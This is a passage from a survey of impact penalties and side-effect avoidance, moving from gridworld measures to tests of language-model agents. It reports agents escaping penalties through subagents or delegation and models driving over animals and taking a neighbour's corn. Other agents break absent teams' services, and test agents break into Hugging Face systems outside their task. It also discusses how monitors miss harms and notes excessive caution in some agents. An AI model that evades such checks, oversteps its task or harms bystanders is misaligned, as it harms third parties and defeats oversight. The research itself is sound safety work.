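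Armstrong worked out his examples by hand. Krakovna said in 2020 that he was turning them into gridworlds, and Turner recommended the same project to newcomers. But no published experiment seems to show a trained agent building a subagent to escape an impact penalty.

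## Does the penalty protect the region's inhabitants or only the agent's options?

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself could still do, so a subagent can get around them. Even when the agent works alone, harm to someone else raises the penalty only if it also changes what the agent could achieve.

### A week without electricity

Suppose an agent cuts off a town's electricity for a week to run its workshop. At any point in the week, the agent could restore the earlier state, with the power on, in 10 one-hour time steps.

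Let b be the baseline, in which the town has power, and s′ the state during the outage. One way for the agent to get from s′ to any state y is to restore b first and go on from there. Its best route is at least as good as this one, so

R(s′; y) ≥ γᵣ¹⁰ · R(b; y)

Reachability is never more than 1, so the loss for each state is

R(b; y) − R(s′; y) ≤ (1 − γᵣ¹⁰) · R(b; y) ≤ 1 − γᵣ¹⁰

Relative reachability averages these losses over all states, so it can't exceed the same bound. Without discounting, γᵣ is 1 and the penalty is zero. With γᵣ = 0.99, the deviation is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096.

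Under the inaction baseline, the agent's penalty is therefore at most 0.096λ in each of the week's 168 hours, or about 16λ in total. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for cutting the power and not for keeping it off, because the town would stay without power if the agent did nothing. Neither amount depends on what the outage does to the residents, so the bounds are the same for an evacuated town as for a town with a full hospital.

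The bound assumes that the agent is certain to succeed in restoring the earlier state. If the restart works only 80% of the time and otherwise ruins the grid, the deviation could be as high as 0.2 even without discounting.

AUP has the same gap, even if the designer chooses the right auxiliary goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 for every hour that the town has power, with a discount factor of 0.99. The goal is worth 100 while the power is on. During the outage it is worth 90.4, because an agent pursuing this goal would start repairs at once and lose only ten hours of reward. AUP therefore measures a loss of 9.6. But the agent isn't pursuing this goal, and it leaves the power off for 168 hours. The town's loss, calculated the same way, is 81.5.

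The residents can also lose control over their own lives without any loss to the agent. Suppose the agent turns the power back on but keeps the only switch. It can still bring about every state it could before, but the residents can no longer turn on their own lights. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes this kind of loss. An assistant could steadily reduce a bystander's influence without making any state unreachable, so a reachability measure would not change. The paper instead measures the bystander's own empowerment.

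### Correcting the agent later

In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues give a reason to care about the agent's options anyway. They assume that a true reward function describes everything the designers want, although nobody has managed to write it down. They can accept an agent that wastes time, for example by pacing the factory floor, but not one that destroys what the true task requires. If the agent can still do well under the true reward function, its designers can correct it later and lose little in the long run.

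Turner and colleagues support this with a proposition about the most true reward the agent could collect from a given state onwards. Call this V. Suppose the true reward is always between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent can return to its initial state with certainty in k steps. At worst, it collects nothing on the way back and then continues as if it had just started. So

V(initial) − V(now) ≤ (1 − γᵏ) · V(initial) ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

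The second step holds because an agent that received the maximum reward of 1 forever would collect 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the bound is 9.6 out of a possible 100, the same loss that AUP registered for the town. The bound holds for every reward function in the given range, so the designers do not need to know the true one. It is weak when the return takes a long time, since an agent that needs 300 steps could lose 95 out of 100.

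Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible for an agent to keep its initial state reachable. An agent that has broken eggs for an omelette, for example, has no such guarantee. They also use the proposition to explain why AUP left the SafeLife agent free to move crates, but the measure treats the town's electricity the same way it treats a crate.

The bound does not cover harm that people suffer before the correction. V counts only reward from the present on, so it leaves out whatever the town lost during the week. If a hospital patient died, the agent can't restore the earlier state and the guarantee no longer applies. If a patient spent the week in pain and then recovered, the guarantee can still hold, even though no correction can undo the pain.

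The defence also requires the designers to notice the outage, know what they want instead and be able to change the agent's goal, and the proposition does not establish any of this. The true reward function describes what the designers want, so if they would never care about the people or animals in some region, even a fully corrected agent would have no reason to care about them. I find the defence convincing for furniture and crates, but much less so for anyone who can suffer before the designers correct the agent.

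### A vase in nine places

The power cut was reversible partly because of how we described the town. If the description had included the food in people's freezers, the agent could not have restored the earlier state in 10 steps. If it had included the residents' memories of the week, the agent could never have restored it. A complete description would make almost every action irreversible, so the designer has to leave things out, and the penalty does not protect what is left out for its own sake.

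Even when the description includes something, the penalty may not weigh it sensibly. Suppose a room contains a vase, which is whole or broken, and a patient, who is alive or dead. The room has four possible states, and the agent can irreversibly break the vase or kill the patient. Either act makes half of the states unreachable, so undiscounted relative reachability assigns both the same penalty, 0.5.

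Now suppose the designer also records where the vase stands, and there are nine places the agent can move it to. The vase has ten possible conditions instead of two, and the room has 20 states. Breaking the vase leaves only two of these reachable, so the deviation is 0.9. Killing the patient leaves ten, so that deviation is still 0.5. The vase now counts for almost twice as much as the patient because it is described in more detail, although nobody decided that it should.

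Weights learned from human feedback could make the patient count for more than the vase, but they could not protect the town. Without discounting, the loss is zero for every state, so any weighted average of the losses is zero too. With discounting, every loss is at most 0.096, so any weighted average is too.

It is also unclear how well an agent can learn from people what to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues expect this to depend on the variety of settings in which it receives feedback and on how it generalises from them. They think a built-in penalty would be more reliable, and that combining the penalty with human feedback could reduce the amount of feedback needed.

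### Can a penalty be free of values?

Naiff and Goel think that a measure of impact has to draw on human values, but they give further reasons why building one should be easier than teaching an agent everything that people value. The measure only has to be accurate for small impacts, where the designers want the agent to stay. For larger impacts, it only has to steer the agent back toward small ones. Overestimating an impact is also fairly safe, because it makes the agent too cautious rather than destructive.

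The measure can also include features that nobody cares about in themselves. If the Moon disappeared, many things that people do care about would change, so the Moon is a useful proxy. If people disagree about whether an action has a big impact, the designer can use the highest estimate that anyone gives. This cautious rule would protect the town if the designer asked its residents, but it would not help animals or people whom nobody asked.

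Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact, so that the agent's model of the world stays the same while it learns what people count as a big change. They warn that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

According to Lindner and colleagues, the designer can express values through AUP's auxiliary functions, but then has to choose functions that work well across all possible states. This brings back the problem of writing a good reward function. Without information about values, the AI system in their chemical plant example would lose reward for finding a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. They suggest that the system could treat a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback instead of an automatic reason not to act.

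A penalty can't be entirely free of values, because someone has to choose what it measures. But it might need far less information about values than a complete reward function. Some researchers have tried to get this information from the people who live in the agent's surroundings.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer people's preferences from the state in which a robot finds the world. If Alice has lived with a fragile vase in the middle of her room and it is still whole, she has probably been taking care not to break it.

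Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would walk through it on half of her trips across the room. After ten trips, the chance that it was still whole would be about 1 in 1,000. If Alice cares about the vase, we would expect it to survive, so finding it whole is evidence that she does. Carpets give no such evidence, because they look much the same whether or not she cares about walking on them.

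The algorithm considers the different ways Alice could have acted in the past and how likely each would be if she had a particular reward function. It assumes that she usually picks the better action when the difference is large, but acts almost randomly when it is small. It then finds the reward function that makes the present state most likely, and the robot combines this with the reward function it was given. Shah and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds:

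| Situation | Given reward only | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the shortest route | breaks it | spares it | spares it |
| A toy train moving around a track | breaks it | spares it | spares it |
| Apples on trees and in a basket, but no given task | fails to harvest | fails to harvest | harvests apples |
| A train that needs a battery, with a reward for keeping it running | succeeds | succeeds only if λ is small | succeeds |
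| The same train, with no reward for keeping it running | lets it stop | lets it stop | keeps it running |
| A vase that Alice would never have passed | breaks it | spares it | breaks it |

A simpler penalty on changed features made the robot immediately break the moving train to keep it in place. Under the new method, the robot did not break the train, because the train's position kept changing and did not help to explain Alice's behaviour, so the algorithm gave it no weight. This partly answers Krakovna and colleagues, who expected the method to cause interference in changing worlds because it uses the starting state as its baseline, although one train does not rule out the problem elsewhere.

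The last row of the table shows the main weakness. Alice's route never went near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the algorithm was not given Alice's starting position, it also took into account routes that would have passed the vase, and the robot left it intact. An indifferent agent is especially dangerous to places that nobody visits, where the method has the least evidence. The method can learn from a region that its inhabitants have shaped, provided the designer has a reasonable model of how they act. It would not learn to protect the oxygen in the atmosphere, which Shah and colleagues mention as something that people need but have not arranged.

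The method also requires a model of how the world works, and its designers had to write the list of features by hand and estimate how long Alice had been acting. If they overestimated this time, the robot still learned what to avoid, but it could miss what Alice wanted done. For example, two apples in the basket after 100 steps would suggest that she didn't care much about apples. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to simulate human actions backwards in time. From a single state in a physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill. This is progress towards realistic worlds, but reproducing a skill doesn't show whether an agent avoids side effects.

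### Counting what other people lose

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent a share of the reward that it expects others to receive. In the simplest version, the agent finishes its task first and the others act afterwards. At the end, the agent receives an extra reward of

γ · α · (average of V(s′) over the possible value functions V)

Here V(s′) is the reward someone else can expect after the agent finishes in state s′, and α, the *caring coefficient*, sets how much the agent cares about others. To penalize only harm, the designer replaces V(s′) with the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then gains nothing from making others better off than they were at the start.

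The important difference from AUP is whose abilities count. In a world based on the game Minecraft, two agents need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. An agent that leaves with the key keeps all its own options but locks the other one out. Alamdari and colleagues also tested a version in which the two agents act at the same time, and the first receives α times the second one's reward at every step. The results were:

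| α | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 1/90 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so its behaviour changes at α = 1/90. Even a very small concern for others prevents most of the harm. If the first agent waits its turn, it loses 8 points and the second agent gains 8, which explains the second threshold.

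The version with simultaneous action would also count the power cut. If each resident receives less reward for every hour without electricity, the agent loses a share of that reward for all 168 hours, even if it could easily restore the power. The version that counts value only at the end would not include the power cut if the agent restored the power before finishing.

Counting people's reward as they receive it also helps with the sushi and the flood. The customer benefits from eating, so the agent has no reason to take the dish away. A flood would harm the meadow's inhabitants, so the agent has a reason to build a dam. This goes beyond a penalty on change by giving the agent a reason to help as well as to avoid harm.

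But the designer has to know what the others value. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but do not show how to get realistic value functions. They also want to include natural processes such as waterways among the "others". Someone would then have to decide what counts as good for a river. Different agents' rewards may also be on very different scales, so the designer has to choose caring coefficients that make them comparable.

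A badly chosen coefficient can harm a third party. In another example, a gardener loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through their garden. The first agent walks around the garden if its coefficient for the gardener is 1, but if the coefficient is 10, it loses 50 points building a fence that forces a third agent to take a longer route. The agent can also have a reason never to finish its task, because harm to others lowers its reward only when it finishes. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step reduces the agent's reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the agent can always finish.

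*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. It lets the agent choose only among actions that are acceptable for the recipient, meaning whoever the actions affect. An earlier method by Saisubramanian and others puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as a fixed limit on lost performance allows. Putting the recipient first would stop the agent from causing a blackout to complete a sufficiently valuable task, which a weighted penalty can't rule out. But the designer still has to identify the recipients and decide what is acceptable for them.

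*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty for harming others. Its language-model agents do each other favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. The penalty reduced the rate of harm in these risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less often.

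## Do language-model agents avoid side effects, and do penalties help?

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a mailbox, a code repository or the controls of a machine, and lets it choose which to use. Relative reachability and AUP are hard to apply to such an agent. Relative reachability averages over a set of states, but nobody can list all the states of a company's computer systems. AUP needs a value function for each auxiliary goal, and the agent has no exact ones. The no-op has a rough equivalent, because the agent can leave a tool unused or save an email as a draft instead of sending it.

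Language models may also differ from gridworld agents in what they care about. A gridworld agent starts with no attitude to vases and can get one only from its reward. A language model has learned from human writing, in which people mostly disapprove of breaking things and running over animals, so it might spare things that its task gives it no reason to spare. GPT-4o's refusal in Thorstad's test suggested this, but the model gave up nothing by refusing, whereas it may have to give something up to spare things in the middle of a job.

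### Two units of fuel for a pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models will spend fuel to avoid driving over animals. In its game, a model directs two tractors that carry corn to a barn across a pasture with nine farm animals and nine wild ones. An autopilot steers. When something such as a pig blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model reads what is ahead. The model can choose to drive over the pig, which uses no extra fuel, swerve around it, which usually uses 2 units, or leave the pasture, which uses more. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no memory of earlier ones.

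Swerving takes little fuel compared with a round trip to the crew's own field, which takes more than 20 units. About 22% of swerves take no extra fuel, and the tractors have enough to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

The pasture also contains rocks and hay bales. A model that hits a rock loses 10 units and dents the tractor, so one that hits many rocks has probably misunderstood the game. No model hit more than about 1% of the rocks. A model loses nothing for flattening a bale or an animal, so one that spares animals but flattens bales is not just being careful about everything.

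Nine models each played 30 shifts under each of two briefings. Both briefings told the model that its crew would be scored on deliveries and teamwork. One added morality as a third criterion without defining it. Neither mentioned animals. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove on.

| Model | Animals, morality scored | Hay bales, morality scored | Animals, morality not mentioned |
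|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | 99% (reasoning off) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Without the morality criterion, the models behaved much as an indifferent agent would. Three of them drove over every animal they met, probably including some they could have spared without giving anything up. A need to save fuel does not explain this, since Terra killed 3 animals in 712 encounters under the morality briefing and still brought in more of its own corn than any other model.

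The models could still recognize that people object to killing animals. In its reasoning under the neutral briefing, DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid them, noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and drove over the pig. The game may have encouraged this, because its instructions state that the tractor flattens anything except a rock for free, and a model could take that as permission. Even so, the last column of the table should worry anyone who relies on a model's learned norms to protect what a task leaves out, because a working agent's instructions are usually about its job.

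### An instruction that lists nothing

Impact penalties were meant to protect things without naming them. The morality criterion did this for the animals, because most of the models could work out what a moral driver would avoid. No deviation measure based on reachability could have distinguished a pig from a hay bale in this way.

This protection was fragile. The briefing contained a section of four points about driving mechanics, left over from an earlier version of the game. When Brazilek and colleagues removed it, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 17.8% to about 3%, and Gemini's from 38.7% to about 4%. One of the four points was that flattening was free, but deleting that sentence alone lowered Gemini's rate only to 31.1%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect, so length was not the cause. The researchers suggest that the section made the models think like machine operators following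 rules, but their experiments do not show why it mattered only as a whole.

Reasoning also reduced the killing. With the morality criterion in place, Haiku 4.5 killed 4.5% of the animals it met when reasoning was on and 94.3% when it was off. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 5.4% and 60.9%.

The models also copied human priorities. All nine drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and every model killed more boars than pigs. The researchers suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, but say a model might also treat some of the wild animals as pests. Either explanation suggests that the models would give less protection to a place that nobody owns.

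The criterion did not protect the neighbour's corn. Models took it under both briefings, and when morality counted they still took between 1.9 and 4.3 of the neighbour's five crops per shift. The researchers explain this by the fact that the game never prompted models about the theft, as it did about each animal. But stealing also saved more fuel. From the barn, fetching the neighbour's corn took 12 units instead of 40, a saving of 28, while killing an animal usually saved 2. The larger saving could also explain the theft, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

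Another experiment varied the fuel needed for a swerve from 1 unit to 8. Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17% to 38.7%, while Terra still spared about 95% of the animals. An agent that subtracted a fixed penalty for each dead animal would always swerve up to some fuel limit and never above it. Sonnet 5 changed gradually, so no single λ describes its behaviour. The experiment also doesn't show how much the models would give up to spare an animal, because fuel didn't count toward the score and never ran out.

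Naming the harm was the most effective change. When the briefing listed the treatment of animals as a scored criterion, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 each killed fewer than 1% of the animals. Telling the models only that the shift was an evaluation had a smaller effect on Sonnet 5 and no clear effect on Haiku. A designer who already knows what to protect can therefore protect it fairly well by adding one line of text.

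### Ten points off for a broken service

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, coding agents each own some files in a shared repository. One agent, Alice, needs a change to a file that another agent, Bob, owns. The rules require her to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. Bob can edit his own file, so he often makes the change for her as a favour. Other teams' services also depend on the file, and those teams are absent.

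In each of the experiment's 200 tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but a safe alternative exists. In one, Alice's service needs pages of up to 1,000 items, but the shared limit is 100. Bob can raise the limit for everyone, which harms another team, or create a separate limit for Alice.

Agents earned 10 points for every test their own work passed. Under the penalty, each agent also lost 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team, so λ was effectively 1. The agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna, whose weights did not change during the experiment. They learned about the penalty from the scoring rules and from a running record of the points they had lost.

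The harm rate that fell from 43.9% to 24.1% is a share of completed favours, while the favour rate is a share of all tasks, so the two are easier to compare as counts. The table also includes two versions of the experiment in which agents lost no points but received automatic reports of the failures.

| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 155 | 68 | 87 |
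| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Reports naming the changed files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Reports naming the exact change responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, while the number of safe ones rose by 20, so most of the improvement came from more careful help rather than less help. Some of the caution was excessive. In one pair of matched tasks, Bob made a safe change without the penalty, but with the penalty he only endorsed the proposal and left the edit to the silent reviewer.

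It is less clear that losing points caused the change in the agents' behaviour. Agents that received only reports caused nearly as little harm and did more favours, and agents could also see from the penalty record when they had broken something. The comparison is imperfect because the reports came with an instruction to take earlier failures into account. Still, the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer a penalty to good information. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did fewer favours in the main experiment, but at most 1.4% of its favours on the risky tasks were harmful, even without a penalty or reports.

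When told to make only the changes their own tasks needed, the agents stopped doing favours altogether, including safe ones, and Alice could not finish her work. Keeping the reviewer available worked better. In a separate test of 100 tasks with the reviewer available, the agents did no unreviewed favours, and the agents that needed changes passed 93% of their tests.

This penalty is also narrower than relative reachability or AUP, because the agents lose points only for breaking services covered by the absent teams' tests. They would lose nothing for breaking a service without tests or damaging something other than software.

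### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts AUP to language models. At each step, the agent rates the available actions by how useful they are. Several evaluators, which can be weaker language models, then score the same actions, and their scores take the place of AUP's auxiliary values. The system chooses the action a with the highest value of

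U(a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is the agent's own rating, qᵢ is the score from evaluator i, and a₀ is a cautious default action that plays the part of the no-op. As in AUP, gains count too, so an action loses points even if the evaluators think it is *better* than the default.

After each action, someone or something reports a loss between 0 and 1, and the system updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

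Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and each step without a loss lowers it by 0.01. Nine steps without a loss cancel one loss of 1, so λ holds steady when one step in ten goes wrong. If nothing goes wrong for a long time, λ keeps falling and the agent becomes bolder.

The researchers tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluated its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. These games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. The results are averages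 over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Game reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to their targets. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with the loosest target earned as much as the agent with no penalty, but in *Pendragon Rising* it earned about a fifth less. A designer who can say how much harm is tolerable does not have to guess λ, which is one of the main difficulties with a fixed weight.

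However, Sonnet 4.5 both played and counted the violations, though in separate calls. Any wrong that it tends to overlook would be missing from the choice of default, the feedback that adjusts λ and the reported results. AUP uses random auxiliary goals, but these evaluators were told which kinds of wrongdoing to look for, so the results don't show that the method would protect anything their instructions left out.

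### What an average can hide

The method comes with a theorem. Let λ̄ be a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default, and let λ₀ be the starting weight. After T steps,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It assumes that the default action never causes a loss and that the evaluators penalize every other action. It also assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1, but a count of violations in MACHIAVELLI can exceed 1.

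Multiplying both sides by T turns the bound into a limit on the total loss. Suppose λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The total loss can then be as high as 0.05T + 11, which is 16 over 100 steps and 511 over 10,000. If one of those losses is the destruction of the only meadow of its kind, the guarantee still holds. Losing the meadow adds at most 1 to the total, or 0.0001 to the average over 10,000 steps, and λ rises only after the meadow is destroyed.

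Lowering α to 0 does not solve this, because the limit is still 11 while λ rises from its starting value. The designer could start λ at λ̄, but with α at 0 the agent would then always choose the default. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommends monitoring individual actions separately for those.

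The guarantee also covers only losses that somebody notices. If the monitor misses half of them, the true loss rate can settle at about twice the target. If nobody checks the meadow, the system counts every step that destroys it as harmless and lowers λ.

Late discovery is less serious in theory, since a delay of up to D steps adds at most D to the total loss, but an agent can take a great many steps in a week. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into systems outside their task that belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

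### Charging before the damage

To prevent a single irreversible loss, a system has to assess an action before the agent takes it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes to do this with a form of insurance. Each action that affects the outside world carries a toll equal to its estimated risk minus the risk of a safe default. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft. The contract fixes the default in advance so that the agent's operator can't pick a convenient one later.

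The agent starts with a budget and may take an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise the system blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a human. Chen proves that if every estimate is at least as high as the true toll with probability 1 − δ, the total of the true tolls stays within the budget with at least that probability. For example, an agent with a budget of 10 could not strip a meadow if the estimated toll of doing so were 50.

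Chen also proves that an agent can't reduce its toll by splitting an action into small pieces if the system tracks the cumulative total. This would help with the patient agent that picked 1,000 flowers one at a time under the stepwise baseline. Suppose each flower is worth 1 to the agent and the total toll for n flowers is 0.01n². The 50th flower adds 0.99 to the toll and the 51st adds 1.01, so the agent stops at 50, however long it runs.

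The proof applies only within a boundary that the contract defines. Chen notes that sending the work through another agent is not automatically blocked, so something like Armstrong's subagent remains possible. The contract also has to specify which parts of the world count, such as bank ledgers and databases, so destroying a meadow that it doesn't cover would bring no penalty. The paper contains only theorems and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

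Both a system like this and an agent that is supposed to use it carefully need to know what each tool does. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool is labelled as computing something, reading data, changing data in a way the agent can correct later, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients can't unread it. The agent has to ask the user before any irreversible action, look at data before changing it, and avoid repeating actions that would take effect twice. A program can check all of this by replaying the agent's actions, without a human or another model as judge.

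Before training, a small open model called Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training on good examples raised its rate of completed tasks from 53% to 99% in the office, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had never seen. Its caution transferred less well than its ability to complete tasks. It had learned to ask for confirmation when using tools with particular names, and it lost much of this habit in the shop. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model to make known mistakes less likely, which is the closest thing in their study to a penalty, but this added nothing to training on good examples alone.
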